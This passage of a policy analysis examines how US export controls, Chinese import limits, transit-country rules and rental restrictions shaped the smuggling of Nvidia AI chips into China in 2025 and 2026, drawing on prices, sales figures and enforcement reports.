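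For training, a smuggled B200 server gave a buyer four to five times as much processing power for the money as a legal H20 server, even with the black-market premium. The buyer would also need fifteen H20 servers to match one B200 server, and would have to house, power and connect them all. For running models, the H20 server offered at least half as much bandwidth again per yuan. (These are specifications, and real performance depends on the model and the software.)

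Operators whose customers mainly ran existing models therefore had good reason to stop buying smuggled chips once they expected H20s to return. Operators whose customers trained large models had very little reason to stop, because the H20 had never been a real alternative for that work. The ban should have affected smuggling mainly through the first group. How much smuggling it could have caused depends on the size of that group in 2025, which is unknown.

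The sums also suggest that only part of the demand for H20s shifted to smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban, or more than $3 billion a quarter. The $1 billion that the Financial Times traced is less than a third of that quarterly figure, and some of it would have been spent on smuggled chips even without the ban.

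### What else was happening that spring

The growth in sales after April is harder to attribute to the ban than the drop in July is to its lifting, because several other things changed around April.

The most important factor is that the B200 had just become available. Supermicro announced full production of B200 servers on 5 February 2025 (Supermicro, 2025), and Chinese distributors were selling them by May. Traders told Reuters that their customers were turning to the B200, which Nvidia had begun shipping to other countries in larger quantities that year. B200s would very likely have reached the black market in the spring of 2025 even if the H20 had stayed legal, much as H100s did in 2024, when the H20 was legal.

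Gate of the Era's history fits this account. Its owners set it up two months before the ban, in the same month that Supermicro announced full production, so they cannot have been reacting to it. They may have expected one, since H3C already considered the supply of H20s uncertain in March. But the prospect of selling B200s would have been reason enough to start the business.

Smugglers also faced a deadline, because until 13 May exporters expected the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing to start on 15 May. The US Department of Justice alleges that about $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case went to China between late April and mid-May. According to Fortune (2026), the indictment cites a January text message about the coming restrictions from the Supermicro co-founder to an executive at the Southeast Asian company buying the servers. This looks like a rush to ship before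 the rule took effect, which would have happened even without the H20 ban. Epoch AI points out that some of these servers may also be among those the Financial Times traced, so the two sums cannot simply be added.

After the US dropped the Diffusion Rule, possible controls on Southeast Asia gave Chinese buyers a new reason to hurry, and they rushed to get chips through the region before new rules arrived. Such a rush makes purchases happen earlier, so it can raise the total for three months without adding as much to the total for the year.

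There is also no comparable figure for the months before April, so the $1 billion cannot show by itself that smuggling increased. Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, or 35,000 a quarter, which is more than the 24,000 that Epoch AI calculated from the $1 billion. The difference does not mean that smuggling fell, because their figure is an estimate of the whole market and the newspaper's is a count of traced sales.

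### Why prices fell during the ban

A B200 server cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May and 3 to 3.5 million in July, according to the Financial Times. Traders separately told Reuters in July that the price was above 3 million. The H20 ban removed a legal substitute, which should have pushed black-market prices up, so at first sight the fall is evidence that the ban didn't matter.

The fall in the B200's black-market price is probably weak evidence either way about the ban's effect. Dealers started selling the B200 only in May, so there is no price from before the ban to compare with. The first servers were scarce, and the price fell as more arrived, as would happen with most new products. The ban could still have kept the price higher than it would otherwise have been. Part of the fall may also have come after the reversal, since the newspaper reported the July price ten days after Nvidia's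 announcement.

The fall in price cut smugglers' expected profit from about $190,000 per server in mid-May to between $54,000 and $122,000 in July, assuming the same costs and 2% loss rate as in the earlier example. The high early price would have drawn people into the trade, and their competition would have helped bring the price down. This could have happened without any change in the H20's legal status, although the ban may have raised the early price.

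### Whether sales recovered after July

The US reversal did not bring the H20 back to China in large numbers. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia left China out of its third-quarter sales forecast, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). If buyers had left the black market in July only to wait for the H20, they would probably have returned in the autumn.

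Epoch AI considers it unclear whether smuggling fell after the ban was lifted in July. Its figures cannot settle the question, because its model allows for larger sellers between April and July than in the rest of 2025. Epoch AI allowed for them because the Financial Times had found one such seller, Gate of the Era. A lower estimate for the autumn would therefore partly reflect what the journalists had investigated.

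Purchasing documents show at least that demand for the H200 continued. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, from December 2025, draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. In July a company owned by a county government in Jiangsu sought 48 servers with 384 H200s, for delivery by the end of the year. In October a company in Hubei filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for the telecoms group China Unicom by the following March. Nvidia was not allowed to sell the H200 to China when these buyers made their plans. But tenders show only what buyers want. The largest project in the review, for more than 8,000 H200s in Xinjiang, dates from June, when the H20 ban was still in force.

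Completed purchases are easier to interpret, but the totals are much smaller. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for about $1.7 million. Resellers not authorised by Nvidia often handled the sales. These purchases show that the trade continued, but they are far too few to estimate its size.

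Prices give a better indication. In late 2025 a server with eight B300s, the B200's successor, cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, according to Pan and colleagues. That is a premium of around 15%. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* gives a US price of nearly $400,000 for Nvidia's own B300 system, which would make the premium about 40%. On either figure the premium was lower than the B200's in July, even though the B300 was newer and few legal H20s were arriving. A low premium could mean that buyers had lost interest or that smuggled chips were plentiful. The tenders suggest that chips were plentiful, and Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, also describes the earlier smuggled supply as abundant. Sales therefore probably recovered somewhat, although nobody has published a count. The tighter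 port checks that Reuters relayed in October complicate the comparison because they made smuggling riskier in the same months.

A similar test followed in January 2026, when Chinese customs held H200 chips at the border after the US government had approved their sale. Within days, buyers with urgent needs began asking resellers for smuggled H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. A server with eight of them cost about $330,000, 50% more than Nvidia's official price for China. The legal and smuggled chips were the same, so there was no difference in performance to complicate the comparison, as there was with the H20. However, the report covers enquiries and gives no sales figures. The Chinese restrictions also made smuggling H200s riskier, so the high price could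 reflect higher costs for smugglers as well as more customers.

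## Controls on transit countries, rented computing and enforcement

Smugglers' costs depend mainly on how easily they can buy chips in a transit country and ship them on. For most of 2024 and 2025, US policy did little to raise those costs. The one rule that would have covered every transit country never took effect, and BIS had few people in the region to check where chips went. Chinese companies could also rent the same chips abroad, which reduced the demand for smuggled ones. In November 2026, the US government tightened the rules on both transit countries and renting.

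### What the Diffusion Rule would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the formal text of the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. Nearly all other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would have needed a licence.

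BIS set a ceiling for each country in the middle group of 790 million points of total processing performance, the score used in the 2023 thresholds, for 2025 to 2027. This equalled about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. Data-centre operators could buy chips outside the ceiling if BIS approved them in advance and they met its security requirements. Any company could also receive up to 26.9 million points a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the ceiling. That allowance equalled about 1,700 H100s, or 750 B200s in some 93 servers.

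Smugglers could still have used the exception for small orders. Gate of the Era, the Anhui dealer that sold 800 to 950 B200 servers in about ten weeks of 2025, could have bought that many by splitting the orders among nine to eleven shell companies. The rule would have been a bigger obstacle to the cheaper method, bulk buying through a cloud front, because a front buying that many servers would have needed a licence or advance approval.

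By Grunewald and Aird's rough cost estimates, switching from a front to shell companies would have cut the expected profit on a B200 server in mid-2025 from about $149,000 to $116,000, assuming the top Chinese price and a 2% loss rate. That reduction is noticeable but unlikely to make a smuggler give up the trade. The calculation excludes the greater risk of discovery when many new companies order the same product.

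When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement, but its plans were still incomplete, according to Morrison Foerster. A licence requirement for the main transit countries came eighteen months later.

The withdrawal also caused the doubt about the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. That doubt lasted until the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). For about a year, a seller could have argued in good faith that shipping servers to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary was legal. It is unknown how many sellers did so.

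### How a deadline brings purchases forward

The Diffusion Rule never took effect, so it could influence smuggling only through people's expectations. Exporters had four months before they had to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's client note *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, so buyers had time to act before their costs rose.

Suppose a Chinese data-centre operator planned to buy a B200 server for $489,000 in August. Buying it in May instead would add three months of financing, or about $12,000 at 10% interest. If the operator expects the new rule to raise the price by $33,000, buying early saves $21,000. Buying early is worth even more if the operator fears it won't be able to get the server at all.

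Operators who rushed to beat the deadline probably paid more than those who waited, because black-market B200 prices fell by roughly $70,000 to $140,000 per server between mid-May and July 2025. The operators who rushed could not have known that BIS would drop the rule or that more B200s would reach China so quickly.

A smuggler's decision is simpler because he normally resells a server as soon as it arrives and pays little to hold it. Before the route closes, he wants to move as many servers as he can buy and find customers for. The shipments alleged in the Supermicro case fit this pattern.

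Smuggling should fall after the deadline. The fall may have been small in 2025 because BIS had promised a replacement rule, so buyers still had a reason to hurry.

BIS gave much less notice in November 2026, when the new rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. Shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period. Lawyers had expected parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, so some buyers may still have acted early, but they did not have four months to prepare with a published text and a fixed date.

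### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit under the country's Strategic Trade Act to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. Exporters had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they knew or reasonably suspected that someone would misuse the chips.

The permit rule gave Malaysian customs officers, who do not enforce US law, grounds under Malaysian law to stop a shipment. It also made smuggling riskier for brokers in Kuala Lumpur who had no reason to fear US courts.

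The rule had two weaknesses. It relied on exporters to identify their own cargo, and a smuggler who labels servers as something else will not apply for a permit. It also covered only chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it, so companies could still import chips for data centres there.

Malaysia's rule came on the same day that Nvidia announced it expected licences for the H20, so their effects are hard to separate. Chinese distributors reported lower black-market sales within ten days, and the Malaysian rule could have caused some of that drop, but it was probably not the main cause. Dealers in China had stock to sell, so a new obstacle on the route would have encouraged their customers to buy before supplies ran out, whereas the prospect of legal H20s encouraged them to wait.

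### BIS's resources

Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026, an increase of 23%. That money pays for licensing, administration and enforcement of controls on all kinds of goods to all destinations. In 2024 a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist compared BIS's resources with smugglers' profits. The gap can be calculated from their figures. Their central estimate is that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. If smugglers earned 30% on each $30,000 chip, their gross margin was about $1.3 billion, more than six times BIS's budget. Handling costs of $30,000 per server would reduce that to about $740 million. The number of chips is very uncertain, but the margin after handling costs would exceed the budget even if smugglers had moved only 40,000.

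One inspection that exposes a large front company can stop the diversion of thousands of chips, so an agency does not need to outspend smugglers. But smugglers can afford to spend heavily on concealment. They can set up a new company for every order, rent a real data centre to show visitors and hire people to handle the paperwork. An officer responsible for a dozen countries cannot check every buyer, let alone return a few months later to see whether the servers are still there.

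### Gaps in the checks

Later findings suggest that more staff would have solved only part of the problem. In November 2026 the Financial Times traced how Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) summarised the newspaper's account in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*.

Nvidia asks companies that buy chips in bulk for at least three years of company records and proof that most of their managers and owners are not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed's founders built the cloud business on the overseas arm of a Chinese games company, which may explain how such a young company could show a corporate history. Its ownership remains unclear, but C4ADS (2026) describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

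The Commerce Department put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its trade blacklist in March 2023 but left out Inspur's US affiliate, Aivres, which remained an Nvidia partner and could keep buying chips. A newspaper reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported goods with a declared value of $4.6 billion from Aivres in the 12 months from December 2024, and its sources said that many of the chips went on to China.

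In late 2024, BIS officials visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site and found advanced chips still in their boxes, not installed in servers, which they took as a sign that someone might send them to China. If the Financial Times has the dates right, most of the $4.6 billion in imports came after that visit. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, gives the same total for 2022 to 2025, which would put some of the imports earlier. Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

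At the mid-2025 price of a B200 server, $4.6 billion buys about 14,000 servers, or 113,000 chips. That is five times the Diffusion Rule's three-year ceiling for all of Malaysia. Megaspeed could have imported that many under the rule only if BIS had examined its ownership and approved it as a data-centre operator. The rule would therefore have been a bigger obstacle to Megaspeed than to a network of small shell companies.

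Approved sales would still have needed checking. C4ADS concluded in September 2026 that closing the enforcement gap required meaningful checks on end users after the sale and sustained work between BIS and governments in the region. The case of the boxed chips in Malaysia shows that checks after delivery achieve little unless officials act on what they find.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

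Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally use banned chips lawfully as long as it did not own them and they stayed abroad. The investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". For example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy B200s, install them in Johor and rent them over the internet to a customer in Shenzhen.

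BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider of rented computing might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The text of the November 2026 rule goes further, with claims about the legality of earlier remote access that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Some past rentals may therefore have been less clearly legal than the companies involved assumed.

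Renting suits many companies that might otherwise buy on the black market. The customer doesn't have to find a dealer, repair chips without Nvidia's help or risk paying for a server that never arrives. Large Chinese technology companies have the most reason to rent, because they avoid smuggled hardware for fear of US sanctions. In the summer of 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network.

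The rental price also limits what some buyers will pay for a smuggled server. At a hypothetical rent of $3 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $210,000 a year, including electricity, staff and repairs. A company that can work abroad could therefore rent them for more than two years for $489,000, the price of a smuggled B200 server in mid-2025. Owning the server is cheaper only if the company uses it heavily for several years.

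Some buyers cannot rent chips abroad. A hospital or government office may have to keep its data inside China, and a military institute would be unlikely to send its work to a foreign data centre. Foreign operators may also have no capacity left. These buyers would still want chips in China however cheap renting became, so renting could reduce smuggling in 2024 and 2025 without ending it.

### The rule of November 2026

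The remote-access rule came amid public criticism of the Commerce Department. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described the department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. BIS acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

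The first part targets the route into China by requiring sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Smugglers could respond by routing chips through a sixth country, so BIS reserved the power to add countries to the list and threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on those that tolerate evasion.

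The second part, on renting, requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which together have about 2.7 times that much processing power.

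An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, because BIS counts data centres that share resources as a single system. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. Operators that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use.

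The rule relies heavily on what sellers know about their customers, and Megaspeed shows how well a company can hide its owners. Sellers must now investigate indirect Chinese ownership, but they may not look very hard, since they earn money from the sale.

Sellers reacted within ten days by offering thousands of B300s, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a CNBC report. Two of CNBC's sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data-centre operators also tried to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

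These early reports suggest that the rule reduced Chinese access to rented chips, but they also point to a new smuggling risk. Owners in Asia have lost the intended customers for thousands of B300s and want to sell them, while the companies in China that planned to use the chips still need computing. A smuggler who can get past the new licence requirement may find chips easier to buy than before.

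### What the prices of 2026 show

In late 2025 an eight-chip B300 server cost about 15% more in China than in the United States, based on figures that Pan and colleagues reported. The price then rose steeply. The table compares reported prices with a US price of $500,000 to $600,000 and assumes handling costs of $30,000 and no penalties.

| Month in 2026 | Price in China | Premium over the US price | Break-even loss rate |
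|---|---|---|---|
| April | about $1 million | 67% to 100% | 37% to 47% |
| June | about $1.1 million | 83% to 120% | 43% to 52% |
| September | $2 million (quoted) | 233% to 300% | 69% to 74% |
| November | $3 million or more (quoted) | 400% to 500% | 79% to 82% |

The last two rows are the least reliable because they are asking prices. The November figure comes from Joshua Yang's visits to dealers in Shenzhen for a Washington Post report of 25 November. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the highest price as $3.4 million, five to six times the US level. According to Stan, one vendor told the newspaper that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. The newspaper could not verify that the goods were genuine. A dealer with no server, or a fake one, can ask any price, and an honest dealer may accept much less than he first asks.

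The rise is too large for quotes alone to explain, since prices had already doubled by June. A worldwide shortage doesn't explain it either, because the US price rose far less, though American buyers may have had to wait for delivery at that price. The cause must be mostly specific to China. Either smuggling became harder, or demand grew among buyers with no alternative.

Enforcement probably explains a good part of the price increase. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, linked the higher prices to a crackdown on smuggling after a period of abundant supply. Chinese customs checks also made the smuggling route riskier. BIS had not yet issued the US restriction on renting by September, so the restriction cannot explain the increase up to then, though some companies may have bought early in anticipation.

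At $6 per chip per hour, twice the hypothetical rent used above, $2 million would rent eight chips for nearly five years. A company that could still rent abroad in September therefore had little reason to pay that much for a server with no warranty. If anyone did pay $2 million, it was probably a buyer who needed the chips inside China or couldn't find capacity abroad. The rule has since added companies that used to rent to this group of buyers, which may have contributed to the further rise in November.

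The prices also show that smuggling became much more profitable. At a 2% loss rate and the middle of the US price range, a smuggler would expect to make about $400,000 on a server in April and $2.4 million in November. Probably few people can still deliver a B300, and those who can are earning exceptional profits. If smugglers competed freely and only covered their costs, a $3 million price would mean that they were losing about four shipments in five or spending over $2 million per server on penalties and concealment, and nothing reported comes close to either.

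Enforcement and the reward for smuggling therefore rose together, as the analysis of incentives predicts when a government closes a route and buyers have few alternatives. Enforcement will continue to hinder smuggling, but profits on this scale give smugglers a strong reason to find new suppliers and transit countries. If prices fall quickly while the controls stay in place, new routes have probably opened, whereas if prices remain several times the US level, the controls are keeping most chips out.

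The price roughly tripled between April and November, so smugglers could have taken in as much money by selling a third as many servers. No public count of smuggled servers covers those months.

Prices in 2026 show that at least some Chinese buyers will pay several times the US price when supply is short. In 2024 and 2025, buyers generally paid 15% to 50% above the US price. Premiums were lower in those years partly because demand was weaker and buyers had legal alternatives, but such small premiums would have been unlikely if US controls had made chips scarce on the black market.

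## What was legally shipped after the controls were loosened

By late 2026 dealers in China were asking several times the US price for smuggled Blackwell servers, even though the United States had agreed to H20 sales in July 2025 and to H200 sales that December. US permission did little for most buyers because it is only one condition for a legal sale. There are four others:

- BIS has to grant a licence for the shipment.
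- Nvidia has to accept the terms that come with the licence.
- The Chinese government has to let the chips in.
- A Chinese company has to want them at the price Nvidia charges.

### The H20 trade before the ban

Until April 2025 Nvidia needed no licence for the H20, China let the chip in, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that imports in that period were worth almost $18 billion. They come to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its processing speed relative to an H100. An H100 is about 6.7 times as fast as an H20, so this is nearly 1.5 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each.

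H20 sales were growing when the ban came. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before it needed a licence and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, well over twice its average quarterly H20 sales before the ban. Some of the later demand was probably stockpiling by customers who feared a ban, so $8 billion may overstate what they would have kept buying each quarter.

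Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and for supplies it had already committed to buy. It had few customers for the chip outside China.

### Why few H20s followed the reversal

The US government granted licences in August 2025, but the terms were unclear. That month the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation for this arrangement. Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter, though it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in that quarter if "geopolitical" issues allowed.

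Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's next call with investors. At $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips. Kress reported in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion, so the H20 contributed less than 0.1% of it.

Nvidia blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China for the large orders that never came. The geopolitical explanation fits reports from those months that Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases. Competition is harder to separate from official pressure, because a company that turned down the H20 for a Huawei chip may have found the Huawei chip good enough, or may have wanted to please the government. Supply cannot explain the shortfall, since Nvidia thought it could ship at least forty times as much as it did. The 15% share is also a poor explanation,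 because Nvidia made that estimate after the administration had announced the share.

Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide to where its chips went, because it is based on customers' billing locations and the chips may be shipped elsewhere. Customers who gave China as their billing location still accounted for $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, according to a second story in Fortune (2025), although Nvidia sold no H20s there. Revenue billed to Singapore, a transit country, rose 80% to $10.1 billion in the same quarter. But Nvidia said that it almost always shipped these products elsewhere, and that 99% of the Singapore-billed revenue from controlled data-centre chips came from customers based in the United States.

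### US terms for the H200

The terms for the H200 were firmer. BIS wrote the licensing policy into its regulations in January 2026, and the government settled on a way to collect its 25%. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia brings them into the United States before sending them to China. The government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The detour may also have a legal purpose, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

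The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If all ten bought the maximum, they would have a million H200s, with more than four times the processing power of all the H20s imported before the ban. Shipments to China also cannot exceed half of what US customers have received, so sending a million H200s to China would require two million to have gone to US customers.

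Nvidia accepted these terms, though the chip became a less attractive product. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said that H200 shipments were lowering the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The company-wide margin was 75%. A lower margin doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia earned less on each chip. Suppose a chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100. If Nvidia raises the price to $133 and gives the government a quarter of that, it still earns $75, but its margin falls to 56%.

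### China's limits on imports

H200 sales stalled because China did not consent to them. Chinese customs officers held H200s at the border in January 2026, and months passed without large deliveries. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, a fifth of the number the US had allowed.

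ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By then, China was granting import licences case by case. Companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland, where there was not enough electricity to run them.

In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running all the stored chips would take about 750 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a large power-station unit. One of Reuters' sources said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about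 10,000 H200s on the mainland in the previous few months.

The United States has no further say over whether the stored chips cross into the mainland to reach their licensed buyers. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considers the chips to have already arrived in China.

### How many H200s Nvidia sold

The table converts Nvidia's reported sales into rough amounts of computing power, assuming prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $27,500 for an H200. The H200 price follows from the January 2026 report that an eight-chip server cost $330,000 on the black market, 50% above Nvidia's official price for China.

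| Nvidia's quarter to | Chips | Sales to China | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 57,000 |
| July 2025 | H20 | none | none |
| October 2025 | H20 | about $50 million | 600 |
| July 2026 | H200 | less than $890 million | less than 32,000 |
| October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion | 87,000 |

The July 2026 figure comes from Kress's statement that H200s for China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue. The October figure may include some H20s, which would make the last estimate too high.

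Legal sales recovered fifteen months after the United States lifted the H20 ban, reaching about half their early 2025 level in dollars. They were higher in processing power, because the H200 provides about three times as much per dollar as the H20. Licensed sales to China had become a minor part of Nvidia's business, making up about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026.

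These sales do not match the estimated stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would be worth $16.5 billion at $27,500 each. Nvidia's sales in the last two quarters of the table come to at most $3.3 billion, or about 120,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, perhaps because customers pay only once China lets the chips in. The estimate may also be too high. The reported deliveries to the mainland fit Nvidia's sales figures better, at about 50,000 chips if "several" companies means five.

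### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. She had become interim chief executive the week before, after Jensen Huang resigned.

The halt in shipments was new. Her forecast for the next quarter also left out sales to China, but that alone is weak evidence that sales would stop, because Nvidia had left China out of its August forecast too and then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips there.

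China's restrictions probably explain much of Nvidia's decision to stop sending chips. If its customers already have hundreds of thousands of chips that they cannot bring into the mainland, there is little point in sending more. Nvidia also loses little by stopping. It told investors in August that it expected limited supply to hold back its growth until at least early 2028, and that sales to China lowered its margin.

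US politics may also have contributed to the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the halt came one day after BIS filed its remote-access rule and on the same day that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security, export controls and trade. Huang had lobbied for months for the H200 decision. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

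Chinese companies lost two legal substitutes for smuggled chips. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s by 17 November, and US restrictions on large-scale chip rentals abroad took effect on 19 November.

### The position of Chinese chips

The Chinese government restricts Nvidia's chips because it wants the country to depend less on American technology. Whether Chinese companies can do without them depends on how good Chinese chips are, and accounts of that differ. James concluded in August 2026 that Chinese chips dominated the Chinese market and that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia. According to the Reuters story on the Hong Kong stockpile, the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, which make it useful for training, especially with Nvidia's software.

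Both can be right, because a chip can sell best and still be worse for the most demanding work. Consistent with this, The Information described a policy under which officials were willing to let companies train models on H200s but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

This helps to explain why the H20 fared so badly after July 2025. The H20 is best at inference, the very work that officials wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. The H200 is good at training, where Chinese chips were weaker, and officials let some of them in. (The Information's report came a year after the H20's return, so officials may have been less clear about the distinction in 2025.)

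Chinese companies' orders suggest that they would still buy far more from Nvidia if they could. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. At list prices the cards would cost over $35 billion, nearly twice as much as all the H20s imported before the ban. The orders may not be filled, because the Chinese government could block the cards as it blocked the H200. But the three companies can buy any Chinese chip on the market, and they would probably not have ordered Nvidia's cards if Chinese chips met all their needs.

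Chinese chips reduce demand for smuggled chips mostly by replacing weaker Nvidia products. Data-centre operators can increasingly use Huawei's chips for inference instead of buying on the black market. For training, Huawei's chips are a poorer substitute, and Chinese import limits keep legal H200s scarce. The limits can therefore increase smuggling even as the domestic industry grows, unless customs checks also stop smuggled chips.

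### Whether legal sales displace smuggling

Nvidia has defended sales to China mainly on economic and strategic grounds. In August 2025 Kress said that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy". Huang argued for years that export controls shut American companies out of China and encourage Chinese competitors. In April 2026 he said that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". The administration takes a similar view of exports in general. BIS said in the press release for its November rule that it was committed to promoting the adoption of American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes.

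One argument based on this position is that companies that can buy Nvidia chips legally have little reason to deal with smugglers. Black-market sales fell in July 2025, when buyers expected the H20 to return, which supports this argument.

Opponents of the H200 arrangement, often called China hawks, want to deny Chinese AI companies computing power and preserve the American lead. They think legal chips mostly add to what China already gets from smugglers. They can also point out that smugglers earn the most from Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, so no licensed sale directly replaces them.

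The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities, the number of chips smuggled into China and the total number China gets. Suppose the United States licenses 100,000 H200s for China and smuggling falls by 40,000 chips of the same power. Legal sales would have displaced a good deal of smuggling, but China would still end up with 60,000 more chips. To reduce China's total, each legal chip would have to displace more than one smuggled chip on average. That is very unlikely, because legal sales also attract companies that would never have bought on the black market, where prices and risks are higher.

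Displacing smuggling is therefore a good reason to allow legal sales only if smuggling does harm beyond the computing power it delivers. For example, it might supply military users whom a licence would exclude, or build networks that could later smuggle better chips. Someone concerned only with China's total computing power should oppose the sales even if they displace smuggling effectively. To persuade that person, supporters would have to point to the revenue from the sales or argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American chips.

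Events in 2026 show that US permission alone does not displace smuggling. The H200 became eligible for a licence in January, but at the end of October an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $860,000), according to one of Reuters' sources. That was about three times the price a year earlier and four times Nvidia's official price in January. Buyers would not pay that much if legal H200s were readily available.

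The same source said that Blackwell servers were being offered for more than 20 million yuan, over three times the price of an H200 server, although a B200 server has only about 2.3 times the processing power. Dealers evidently thought that some customers would pay extra for the newer chip even when they could buy an H200, so Blackwells would probably keep some of their premium if H200s were plentiful. However, these are asking prices from one person, and H200s were themselves scarce.

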